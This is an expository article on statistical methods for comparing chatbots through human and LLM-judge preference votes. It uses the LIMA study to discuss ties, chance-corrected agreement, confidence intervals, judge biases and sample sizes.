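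The developers differed most from the other groups, particularly in the pairwise votes. On many of the eight qualities tested, their results differed from another group's by more than 0.4 in effect size. When win rates are near 50%, that is a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two groups' estimates of the gap between two chatbots. The developers tended to see larger differences between chatbots than the other groups did. Ratings from 1 to 5 were more stable, rarely differing by more than 0.2 between groups, except for the developers' ratings. Finch and colleagues therefore recommend ratings, and advise against using developers to predict what laypeople will think. But they had only three developers and eight students who read the conversations, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

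Their study also shows why agreement on single items is not enough. On individual conversations, the developers agreed with other groups at least as well as those groups agreed with each other, yet the developers' overall comparison of the chatbots differed the most from the rest. In LIMA's case, researchers and crowd workers agreed on single pairs about as often as crowd workers agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a panel of researchers would have given LIMA the same win rate.

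Careless voters can change the result of a comparison. Lee and colleagues usually collected three votes per pair of answers, from roughly a thousand crowd workers. In one comparison, voters slightly preferred an older chatbot to Blender, one of the strongest systems in the study. When the researchers read through the votes, they found 54 for a clearly worse answer, all cast by seven people. Without those votes, the older chatbot would not have won. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many workers judged each pair or whether they screened the workers.

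### What the question asks

LIMA's voters were told to imagine that they had a "super-intelligent AI assistant" and needed help with the question. They judged which answer best satisfied them by choosing one of three options: A is significantly better, B is significantly better, or neither is significantly better.

The word "significantly" sets a high bar for choosing a winner, so a voter with a mild preference for GPT-4's answer could reasonably choose "neither". The headline 43% counts that vote in LIMA's favor. A five-point scale would separate mild preferences from ties. Voters were also asked about satisfaction rather than truth, so someone who was happy with a wrong answer could choose it and still be following the instructions.

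Another option is to ask reviewers several questions about each pair of responses. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) had reviewers compare stories on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better", once for how well the story followed the instructions and once for writing quality. This takes longer, but a single overall vote doesn't show whether a chatbot won because it followed the instructions better or because it wrote better.

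Ratings can also depend on what else is on the screen. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked 77 crowd workers to rate chatbot replies with any number they liked. Some also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. When people rated readability and coherence on the same screen, the reference raised the average rating from 59 to 73. It also made raters more consistent. Their consistency on readability, for example, rose from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

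That increase in consistency, which a researcher would normally welcome, probably came from people staying close to the same number rather than seeing the replies more clearly. The experiment used ratings, so it doesn't measure how large such effects are in pairwise votes. But it shows that agreement between voters is weak evidence that they are measuring the right thing.

### What 82% agreement means

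To check how consistent the voting was, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers, researchers and GPT-4 judge the same 50 pairs of answers. They scored agreement with "tie-discounted accuracy", which gives two voters one point if they cast the same vote, half a point if exactly one of them calls a tie, and nothing if they choose opposite answers. Agreement was 82% among crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and researchers, and 78% among researchers.

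An agreement score of 82% on 50 pairs is 41 points. Two voters could reach it by agreeing on 41 pairs and contradicting each other on 9, or by agreeing on 32 and earning half a point on each of the other 18, where only one of them called a tie. Their rate of exact agreement could therefore be anywhere from 64% to 82%.

It also helps to know what random voting would score. If two people choose among the three options with equal probability, they cast the same vote a third of the time. Exactly one of them calls a tie 4/9 of the time, so their expected score is

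1/3 + (1/2 × 4/9) = 5/9, or about 56%

More generally, if both voters choose A, B and "tie" at random with probabilities a, b and t, they score a² + b² + t on average. This is never below 50%, and it rises when ties are common or one option dominates.

A chance-corrected measure takes this into account. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

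Kappa is 0 when voters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Putting in 82% and 56% gives about 0.59, so the crowd workers got about three-fifths of the way from random voting to perfect agreement. This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the three options were equally popular, and Zhou and colleagues do not give the vote shares for these pairs. (Cohen's original kappa counts only exact matches. With half points for ties, it becomes a weighted kappa.)

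Agreement can look much weaker once it is corrected for chance. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed 56% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, was only 0.12.

Kappa can also be misleading. Suppose one chatbot is so much better that two voters each pick it 90% of the time. They would agree on 82% of pairs by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so 82% exact agreement would give a kappa of zero, even if both voters read carefully. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gives this as a reason why kappa can be low when raw agreement is fairly high. Readers therefore need raw agreement, kappa and the vote shares.

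Fifty pairs is also a small sample. The margin of error on LIMA's 82% is between 7 and 11 percentage points either way, depending on how many half points it includes, so the differences between 78%, 81% and 82% mean very little. *SABER-Math* (2026), which uses the same scoring rule to check a language model's judgments of mathematical search results, has 200 pairs, and its 78% agreement has a margin of about 6 points.

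A comparison can be useful even when agreement between voters is low. In Lee and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, which they call "seemingly unacceptably low", yet they could rank the chatbots with statistical significance. Random disagreements cancel out over enough votes, but a bias that most voters share remains and can even raise their agreement.

### Letting a language model judge

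Zhou and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, giving it the same instructions and answers. Its votes showed largely the same trends as the human ones. GPT-4 scored 78% agreement with the crowd workers and 79% with the researchers, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that it was on a par with human annotators.

Recent studies support that conclusion for ordinary chat, with some complications. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges, including frontier models of April 2026. The judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench answer pairs that both had compared, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51, a gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

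Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between 85% raw agreement and the best judge's kappa of 0.51. Votes for A, B and ties are reportedly balanced on this test, so chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The raw figures leave out pairs that the experts called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining difference. If so, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% exact agreement with ties included. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that people agreed with each other about 63% of the time, with ties included, in the original 2023 MT-Bench study. The best judges thus seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

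How well an LLM judge agrees with human reviewers depends heavily on the question. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compared the two on both of its questions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared them on replies to people who need care, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared them on whether a chatbot's response broke a specific rule.

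| What people and the LLM judged | Comparisons | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a response broke a given rule | 180 | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| Which caregiving reply was better | 400 | 81.3% | 0.64 |
| Which story followed its instructions better | 30 | 63.3% | 0.54 |
| Which story was better written | 30 | 40.0% | 0.08 |

These figures are not strictly comparable, since the studies used different scales and the story study was very small. But with the same stories and reviewers, the same judge was far worse at assessing literary quality than instruction-following. On rule-breaking, two people agreed with each other (kappa 0.76) only slightly more than the judge agreed with them. An overall preference vote like LIMA's lies somewhere between these extremes.

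A judge's agreement with human preferences is also a poor guide to whether it can recognize a correct answer. Norman and colleagues tested judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs labeled for correctness. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar kappas on MT-Bench preferences (0.47 and 0.49) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.28 and 0.88).

Agreement figures can also hide position bias. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. Frontier models were usually better, but GPT-5.4 was still off by 8 points. Some of the most biased judges were also extremely consistent when they saw the same pair again. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, so Zhou and colleagues'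 finding that GPT-4 "almost always agrees with itself" is not much reassurance.

A judge's position bias can change direction with the task. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). When it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it showed position bias on 329 pairs and favored the second summary in 273 of them. A developer therefore can't use someone else's study to correct for a judge's position bias.

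Fortunately, it is easy to measure by showing the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a simple way to separate the two effects. Score each verdict from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the judge's preference for a given chatbot and b its preference for whatever comes first. Then

score with the chatbot first = q + b
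score with the chatbot second = −q + b

The value q is half the difference between the scores, and b is half their sum. For example, if the judge gives +1 when the chatbot comes first and +2 when it comes second, q is −0.5 and b is 1.5. The judge slightly prefers the other chatbot, and much more strongly prefers whichever chatbot comes first. The method treats the steps between verdicts as equal, but they are only roughly equal, and less so near the ends of the scale.

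Self-preference is harder to detect. In Zhou and colleagues' LIMA study, GPT-4 compared its own answers with LIMA's and preferred LIMA's 19% of the time. This doesn't show whether GPT-4 was biased, because its answers may have been better in most of the other cases. Early research by Koo and colleagues had the same difficulty, because GPT-4 strongly preferred its own answers but was also one of the best models in their test.

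Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a fairer baseline. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of the two and measured how likely it was to vote for that answer anyway. Then they replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. A judge that errs only because the questions are hard should make the same mistake both times. On one set of open-ended prompts, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 38%, only 5 points higher than for the substitutes. For Gemma-2-9B the difference was 23 points. In their reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the self-preference findings lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found no significant self-preference across ten judges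 after controlling for quality, though individual judges varied widely. Self-preference is therefore real in some models but smaller than early reports suggested.

Comparing two answers side by side can make a model judge's biases worse. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 319 pairs in which the worse answer looked impressive but did not follow the instructions. GPT-4 picked the right answer 82.8% of the time when it graded each answer separately, and 77.7% when it compared them side by side. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 78.1% to 68.0%. In 64 of 100 sampled wrong verdicts, the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaws but still chose it.

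On ordinary MT-Bench answers, the result was the opposite. GPT-4 matched human votes 67.9% of the time when it compared answers side by side and 54.6% when it graded them separately. Some of this gap may come from ties between separate grades, but *MENLO* (2025) also found that judges graded more accurately when they saw both answers together. Side-by-side comparison therefore seems the better default, but it is riskier when one chatbot has learned to write answers that look good. Jeong and colleagues suggest having the judge analyze each answer alone before comparing them. This raised GPT-4's score on the misleading pairs to 80.9% but lowered its score on the ordinary ones by about 2.6 points.

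Adding more LLM judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) pooled the votes of eight judges on answers containing advertising, and their majority vote still did worse than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes a similar point about swapping the order of the answers, which removes position bias but not the biases that all judges share.

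### A minimal protocol

A small team could run a reasonable comparison as follows.

1. Write down the question first. If it is about a tuning method, tune both chatbots from the same base model. If it is about products, record the version and date of each.
2. Get at least 300 prompts from people who have not seen the training data, and fix the list before generating any answers. Publish the rule for discarding prompts.
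3. Choose each chatbot's generation settings in advance and take one answer per prompt. For a subset of prompts, take five or more answers to see how much they vary.
4. Remove the chatbots' names, including any mention in the answers themselves, and randomize which answer comes first.
5. Recruit voters who resemble the intended users and collect three votes per pair. Include a few pairs with an obvious winner, and decide beforehand how many of these a voter can get wrong before being excluded. Send prompts that need special knowledge to people who have it.
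6. Offer five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Ask about correctness separately, and let voters say that they can't tell.
7. Publish the number of votes for each option, along with exact agreement and a chance-corrected measure.
8. If an LLM judge is to replace some of the voters, show it every pair in both orders and count a reversed verdict as a tie. Check it first against human votes on about 200 pairs from the same test, and use a judge that is not one of the contestants.

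## Turning votes into a conclusion

LIMA's headline 43% against GPT-4 adds wins and ties together. Zhou and colleagues also published the separate percentages, both for their crowd workers and for GPT-4 as the judge:

| LIMA against | Crowd workers: win / tie / loss | GPT-4 as judge: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
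| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |

The crowd workers' figures match the ones Nardo used in *MetaAI*. LIMA's 43% is 18% wins plus 25% ties. By the same sum, OpenAI could have reported that people found GPT-4's answers equal or better in 82% of cases. Both statements are true because both figures include the ties. The two shares always add up to 100% plus the tie rate, so both chatbots can be "equal or preferred" more than half the time. This happened with DaVinci003 (65% for LIMA, 56% for DaVinci003) and with Bard (58% for LIMA, 67% for Bard).

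Net preference, the share of wins minus the share of losses, avoids this problem because it can be positive for only one side. LIMA's was −39 points against GPT-4 and +9 against DaVinci003.

### Three ways to treat a tie

Leaderboards usually report a single win rate, so someone has to decide how to count ties. The easiest option is to drop them, which leaves LIMA with 18 wins in every 75 remaining votes against GPT-4, or 24%. Another is to count each tie as half a win for each side, which gives LIMA 18 + 12.5 = 30.5%. Chiang and colleagues treated ties this way in Chatbot Arena, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024).

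Nardo instead estimated what voters would have chosen if they had been unable to call a tie. The calculation goes as follows.

1. Suppose each voter's preference is a number drawn from a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation 1. A positive number means the voter likes LIMA's answer more.
2. The voter chooses LIMA only if the number is above some threshold ε, and GPT-4 only if it is below −ε. Anything in between is a tie.
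3. LIMA won 18% of votes, so 18% of the curve lies above ε. On a standard bell curve, that point is 0.915 above the mean, so ε − μ = 0.915.
4. GPT-4 won 57%, so 57% of the curve lies below −ε, which gives −ε − μ = 0.176.
5. Adding the two equations removes ε and gives μ ≈ −0.55.
6. About 29% of a bell curve with that mean lies above zero, so LIMA would win 29% of votes.

The method in effect gives LIMA about 11 of the 25 points of ties and GPT-4 about 14, on the assumption that most voters who called a tie leaned slightly toward the stronger chatbot. That is close to an even split, and the two methods agree to within about a point for all five opponents.

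The choice matters more on a rating scale. Many leaderboards use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(rival's share / LIMA's share)

| Treatment of ties | LIMA's share against GPT-4 | GPT-4's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 24% | about 200 |
| Nardo's model | 29% | about 156 |
| Split equally | 30.5% | about 143 |

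The same 300 prompts therefore put GPT-4 ahead by anything from 143 to 200 points, before allowing for chance. (These conversions are new arithmetic on the published percentages, as are the intervals and sample sizes below unless a source is named.)

Long-standing statistical models for ties differ in the same way. Ameli and colleagues describe two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 uses a threshold like Nardo's but replaces the bell curve with a logistic one. Applied to LIMA and GPT-4, it also gives a gap of 156 points. In the Davidson model of 1970, the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the two chatbots' strengths, so the gap is 200 points, the same as with ties dropped.

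Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to Chatbot Arena votes, using the same tie parameter for every pair of chatbots, and the errors on ties exceeded 10%. They then let the parameter vary by pair, based on a contribution from each chatbot, and the errors fell about a hundredfold. So some chatbots seem to produce more ties than others for reasons that a strength score does not capture.

### What a tie means

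Both older models assume that draws become more common as two chatbots get closer in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this on three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. They went through the votes in order, predicted each result from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings. Normally a draw pulls two ratings together. When they skipped that update, predictions improved in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and rating system, even though draws were still among the results being predicted. Skipping the same number of updates at random did not help.

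The average relative gains were small, between 0.5% and 3%. With the Bradley–Terry model on votes about search chatbots, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. But the researchers found a plausible explanation for them. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings had almost no effect on how often draws occurred, though they were slightly rarer among the most uneven pairs.

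LIMA's results look similar. Voters called ties in 25% of comparisons with GPT-4, the most one-sided contest, and in 21% of those with DaVinci003. If voters had used the same threshold for calling a tie in both contests, Nardo's model would predict only about 18% ties against GPT-4. But with 300 prompts, some of that difference could be chance.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports that ties are concentrated in comparisons where voters' preferences are nearly even, whereas Tang and colleagues found closeness irrelevant. The results may differ because Lee measured closeness by the votes between two chatbots, while Tang and colleagues used overall ratings.

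If easy prompts produce ties, a developer can raise a chatbot's "equal or preferred" score by making the test easier. Suppose Zhou and colleagues had added 100 prompts so simple that every voter called a tie. LIMA's "equal or preferred" score against GPT-4 would have risen from 43% to 57%, and its net preference would have improved from −39 to −29. Its win rate excluding ties would have stayed at 24%.

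Whether to drop ties depends on the purpose of the comparison. Ties matter to a user deciding whether to pay for GPT-4, who wants to know how often it would give a noticeably better answer. A developer who wants to know which chatbot is stronger can reasonably drop them, as long as the number of ties is published too. A vote for "neither" doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both useless.

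### How much could be chance

A different set of 300 prompts would have given somewhat different percentages. To estimate how different, score each vote +1 for a LIMA win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, the average score is the net preference d = w − l. The average of the squared scores is w + l, since wins and losses both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

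standard error = √[ (w + l − d²) / n ]

95% interval = d ± 1.96 × standard error

Here n is the number of votes. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method for comparing two models on the same questions. The method is paired because each vote is already a difference between two answers to one prompt.

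For LIMA against GPT-4, d is −0.39 and w + l is 0.75. The standard error is √(0.598 / 300), or 4.5 percentage points, so the interval is −39 ± 8.7. Assuming one vote on each of the 300 prompts, the results are:

| LIMA against | Net preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | +27 | +17 to +37 |
| DaVinci003 | +9 | −1 to +19 |
| Bard | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| Claude | −30 | −39 to −21 |
| GPT-4 | −39 | −48 to −30 |

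The votes clearly show that people preferred LIMA to Alpaca, and preferred Claude and GPT-4 to LIMA. They don't settle the comparison with DaVinci003, which matters most to the argument about human feedback. Zhou and colleagues call LIMA's lead there "striking", but its confidence interval includes zero. If people liked the two chatbots equally, a gap of at least nine points in either direction would occur about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

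Rounding in the published percentages doesn't change this, because with 300 votes, every possible count of wins and losses that rounds to 44% and 35% gives an interval that includes zero. A one-sided test, which checks only whether LIMA is better, would give a probability of about 4%, below the usual 5% cutoff. But that test is only fair if the researchers chose it before seeing which model was ahead. The lead is therefore suggestive, and a larger study might well have confirmed it.

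With GPT-4 as the judge, LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 grew to 31 points, with an interval of +22 to +40. GPT-4's net preferences were further from zero than the crowd workers' against all five opponents. This may be because a language model votes more consistently than a crowd, whose careless votes pull the result toward a tie, or because GPT-4 gave something more weight than the crowd did.

The interval around GPT-4's figure is also too narrow, because it accounts only for the choice of prompts. A different judge model, or different instructions to the same one, could have changed the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated that leaving out this uncertainty made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two uses of LLM judges, on safety and political ideology. If the same were true here, the ±9 points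 would widen to between ±20 and ±31, nearly enough to include zero again. Adding more prompts doesn't fix this. Using Chatbot Arena data, Messing showed that ordinary 95% intervals captured the true value less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around a figure that was still off by the same amount.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

The lack of a significant difference between LIMA and Bard doesn't show that LIMA matches Bard. The interval runs from −19 to +1, so the votes are compatible with a near tie or a comfortable win for Bard. A small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two chatbots. If Zhou and colleagues had used 12 prompts and got the same percentages, even LIMA's interval against GPT-4 would have run from roughly −83 to +5.

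This mistake is common in other comparisons of language models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, one stored with less numerical precision to save memory, performs as well as the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal. Singh says the claims are impossible to check against any standard their authors had set, but does not call them false.

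A non-inferiority test sets such a standard. Before seeing the data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest disadvantage they would accept. They compute the interval and check whether all of it lies on the acceptable side of the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a two-sided 95% interval, which is equivalent to a one-sided test at 2.5%. The test suits cheaper methods like small-data tuning. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, researchers often want to know whether a simpler or cheaper model performs acceptably close to a reference model.

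Medical researchers use the same procedure. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval of −3.8 to +3.9, so the lighter treatment counted as non-inferior.

For LIMA, a margin of 10 points of net preference would mean accepting a 45–55 split with ties divided equally, or a deficit of about 35 rating points.

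- Against DaVinci003, the interval starts at −1, so LIMA passes. It would even pass with a margin of 2 points.
- Against Bard, the interval crosses −10, so LIMA fails, but the votes don't show that it is more than 10 points worse either.
- Against Claude and GPT-4, the whole interval is below −10. LIMA fails, and the votes show that its disadvantage is larger than the margin.

The DaVinci003 result is the best statistical support for the claim that a thousand examples can match RLHF in a preference test. It is stronger than the 65% figure because ties can't inflate it in the same way. But it is an illustration rather than a proper test, because nobody fixed a 10-point margin before the LIMA study, and anyone who chooses a margin after seeing the results can always make it wide enough to pass. The problem that the two chatbots had different base models also remains.

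A claim of equivalence is stricter, since it requires the difference to be small in both directions. The usual method is two one-sided tests, which is the same as checking that a 90% interval lies within the margin on both sides. LIMA's 90% interval against DaVinci003 is about +1 to +17, so with a margin of 10 points the two chatbots can't be called equivalent, because LIMA could be better by more than that.

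With enough data, a difference can also be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean and tested whether they were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. Four models had a statistically significant difference, but it was never more than 4.8 points, and all 12 passed the equivalence test.

### How many votes a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Adapting Miller's sample-size formula to net preference gives

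n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (w + l − d²) / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 5 points with 25% ties, this is 7.85 × 0.7475 / 0.0025, or about 2,350 comparisons. A 10-point difference needs about 580, and a 2-point difference about 14,700. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of votes. Showing that one chatbot is no more than 5 points worse than another takes about as many votes as detecting a 5-point difference, if the two are in fact equal.

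With 300 votes, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. If LIMA's true lead over DaVinci003 was 9 points, the test had only about a 42% chance of finding it significant, and roughly 760 votes would have been needed for an 80% chance. The study had enough votes to show that LIMA was behind GPT-4, but not to show which model was better in LIMA's closest comparisons.

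Lee argues that preference tests are often inconclusive because they have too few votes, rather than because the models are equally good. He leaves out ties and defines the margin as the win rate's distance from 50%, so a 56% win rate has a margin of 0.06. The number of decisive votes needed for 90% power is about 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, or 731 in this example. LIMA won 55.7% of its roughly 237 decisive votes against DaVinci003, a margin that would require about 810.

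In Lee's Chatbot Arena data, the median margin among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes was 0.32, which 26 votes would be enough to detect. But 17.6% of those pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. Lee notes that the large margins are partly due to selection, because pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes. He advises collecting 30 to 100 decisive votes first, using them to estimate how many are needed, and calling the comparison underpowered if that many can't be collected. But an estimate from 50 votes is very rough, so it's safer to plan around the smallest difference that would matter.

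By the same formula, new questions help more than repeated answers. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Using 1,980 different questions with one answer each would reduce it to about 4.2. Repeated answers still make sense when grading is automatic and questions are scarce.

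A more uniform set of prompts can also help. Lee found that MT-Bench, with its curated questions, had 1.5 times less variation between prompts than Chatbot Arena, which made differences easier to detect. But the result then applies to a narrower range of uses.

### When votes are not independent

All of these calculations treat each vote as a separate piece of evidence. They are too optimistic if several people vote on the same pair of answers, because a poor answer will lose most of those votes. A common approximation for votes that come in groups of m is

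effective number of votes = total votes / [ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ ]

where ρ is the correlation between votes in the same group. With three votes on each of 300 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the 900 votes are worth about 450 independent ones. The extra votes still help, but much less than 600 new prompts would.

Repeated voters cause the same problem in a way that is easier to miss. Suppose ten people each judged 30 of LIMA's comparisons. If one of them liked long answers, that taste would affect all 30 of that person's votes. Even a correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same person would reduce 300 votes to the equivalent of 77 independent ones and double the width of the intervals. The LIMA team later added that they had shown the answers in random order and had kept the annotators with the highest agreement in a screening task, but they did not give the number of annotators, so the intervals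 above are a best case.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation within each group of related items. Miller computed these for three common benchmarks whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. They were 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times the ordinary standard errors. If both prompts and voters repeat, the calculation has to allow for both, which is only possible if the researchers record who cast each vote.

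Chance also affects the result before anyone votes. The intervals describe one trained copy of LIMA, and training again on another thousand examples chosen by the same rules would produce a slightly different chatbot. Singh measured a similar effect in two methods of compressing models that use a small sample of text for calibration. Drawing a new sample changed which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons. To make a claim about a tuning method rather than one chatbot, a team should train several copies.

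### What a single average hides

A net preference of +9 can reflect different patterns across prompts. LIMA might have been slightly better than DaVinci003 at everything, or it might have led by 30 points on half the prompts, such as requests for advice, and trailed by 12 on the other half, such as technical questions. In the second case, someone who wanted help with code would be better off with DaVinci003, even though LIMA led on average.

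The published percentages don't separate these cases, and the test was too small to do it well. With 150 prompts of each kind, the interval for each half would be about ±14 points, and for the 70 prompts from Reddit alone it would be about ±21. A developer who cares about particular tasks has to plan for enough votes on each. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, so two fair tests of the same chatbots can produce different winners if one includes more technical questions.

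Averages can also hide preferences that don't form a consistent order. Suppose three people rank three chatbots from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no reward model can represent such a cycle, since it would have to score A higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A leaderboard that gives each chatbot one score can't represent it either.

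Real votes show some of this inconsistency. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of models from Chatbot Arena and found that GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time, but the models did not fit a single consistent order. Chance can produce some of these violations when a pair has few votes. Still, a clear winner doesn't guarantee a meaningful ranking of the other models. LLM judges can also be inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counts it as a failure if a judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie.

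Every comparison in the study included LIMA, which limits conclusions about how its opponents compare with each other. For example, nobody voted between Bard and DaVinci003. With ties split equally, Bard was about 31 rating points ahead of LIMA, and LIMA was about 31 ahead of DaVinci003. Adding these gaps gives a prediction that Bard would win 59% of votes against DaVinci003. That may be right, but it assumes that voters would judge the two chatbots by the same qualities that decided their contests with LIMA.

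## What raters reward besides a correct answer

LIMA's voters chose the answer that satisfied them better and did not have to explain why. They may have judged by accuracy, but also by length, layout or how confident an answer sounded. Other researchers have tried to separate these influences by checking votes against tests with known answers, or by changing an answer's style and seeing how its ratings change.

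### Copying ChatGPT's manner

In early 2023 many developers were making cheap chatbots by using SFT to tune an openly available base model on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

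To compare these imitation models with ChatGPT, the team showed 71 crowd workers pairs of answers to 255 prompts, with the models' names hidden and the order randomized. They took the majority of three votes on each pair, and left out coding prompts because the workers could not review them reliably. The workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

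The team then ran tests with known answers: MMLU, a programming test called HumanEval, and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. On all three, models tuned on the broad mix of ChatGPT output did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, even as the team added more data. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the results were:

| Base model | No tuning | Tuned on the broad mix | Tuned on 6,000 short factual questions |
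|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

An example from Gudibande and colleagues shows how raters could miss a factual error. A user asks how actor-critic improves on REINFORCE. Both are reinforcement learning algorithms. REINFORCE adjusts a model's behavior according to the total reward from a whole attempt, which depends a lot on luck. Actor-critic adds a second network, the critic, which makes the adjustments less noisy by estimating how good each situation is. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct. The imitation model's answer has the same structure, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it claims that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic at all. Gudibande and colleagues judged the whole answer inaccurate, but a rater who didn't already know the algorithms would have little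 besides its form to judge it by.

Tuning taught the model ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model tuned on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 classed 57% of the base model's answers as authoritative in tone, and 99% after tuning on only 20 million tokens.

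This makes LIMA's votes much weaker evidence of accuracy. LIMA's voters were also crowd workers comparing a tuned LLaMA with commercial chatbots, and its headline percentages include ties, as the 70% does. If a 13B model can do this well against ChatGPT while knowing much less, we can't infer from LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 how often LIMA was right.

But the study also supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues based on those votes. More imitation data changed the models' style without adding much knowledge, while a larger base model improved both the test scores and the ratings. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to get the model to use them. They add that a developer whose base model is as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's behavior. One can therefore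 accept the hypothesis and still reject the votes as evidence for it.

The last column of the table fits this view too. Six thousand short answers can cover only a small part of the facts in the test, so much of that gain probably came from learning what kind of answer the test expects. The test accepts only an exact match with a short answer, but the models tuned on the broad mix may have learned from conversations to reply in full sentences. Some of their drop from 17 to 10 could therefore come from a change of format rather than lost knowledge.

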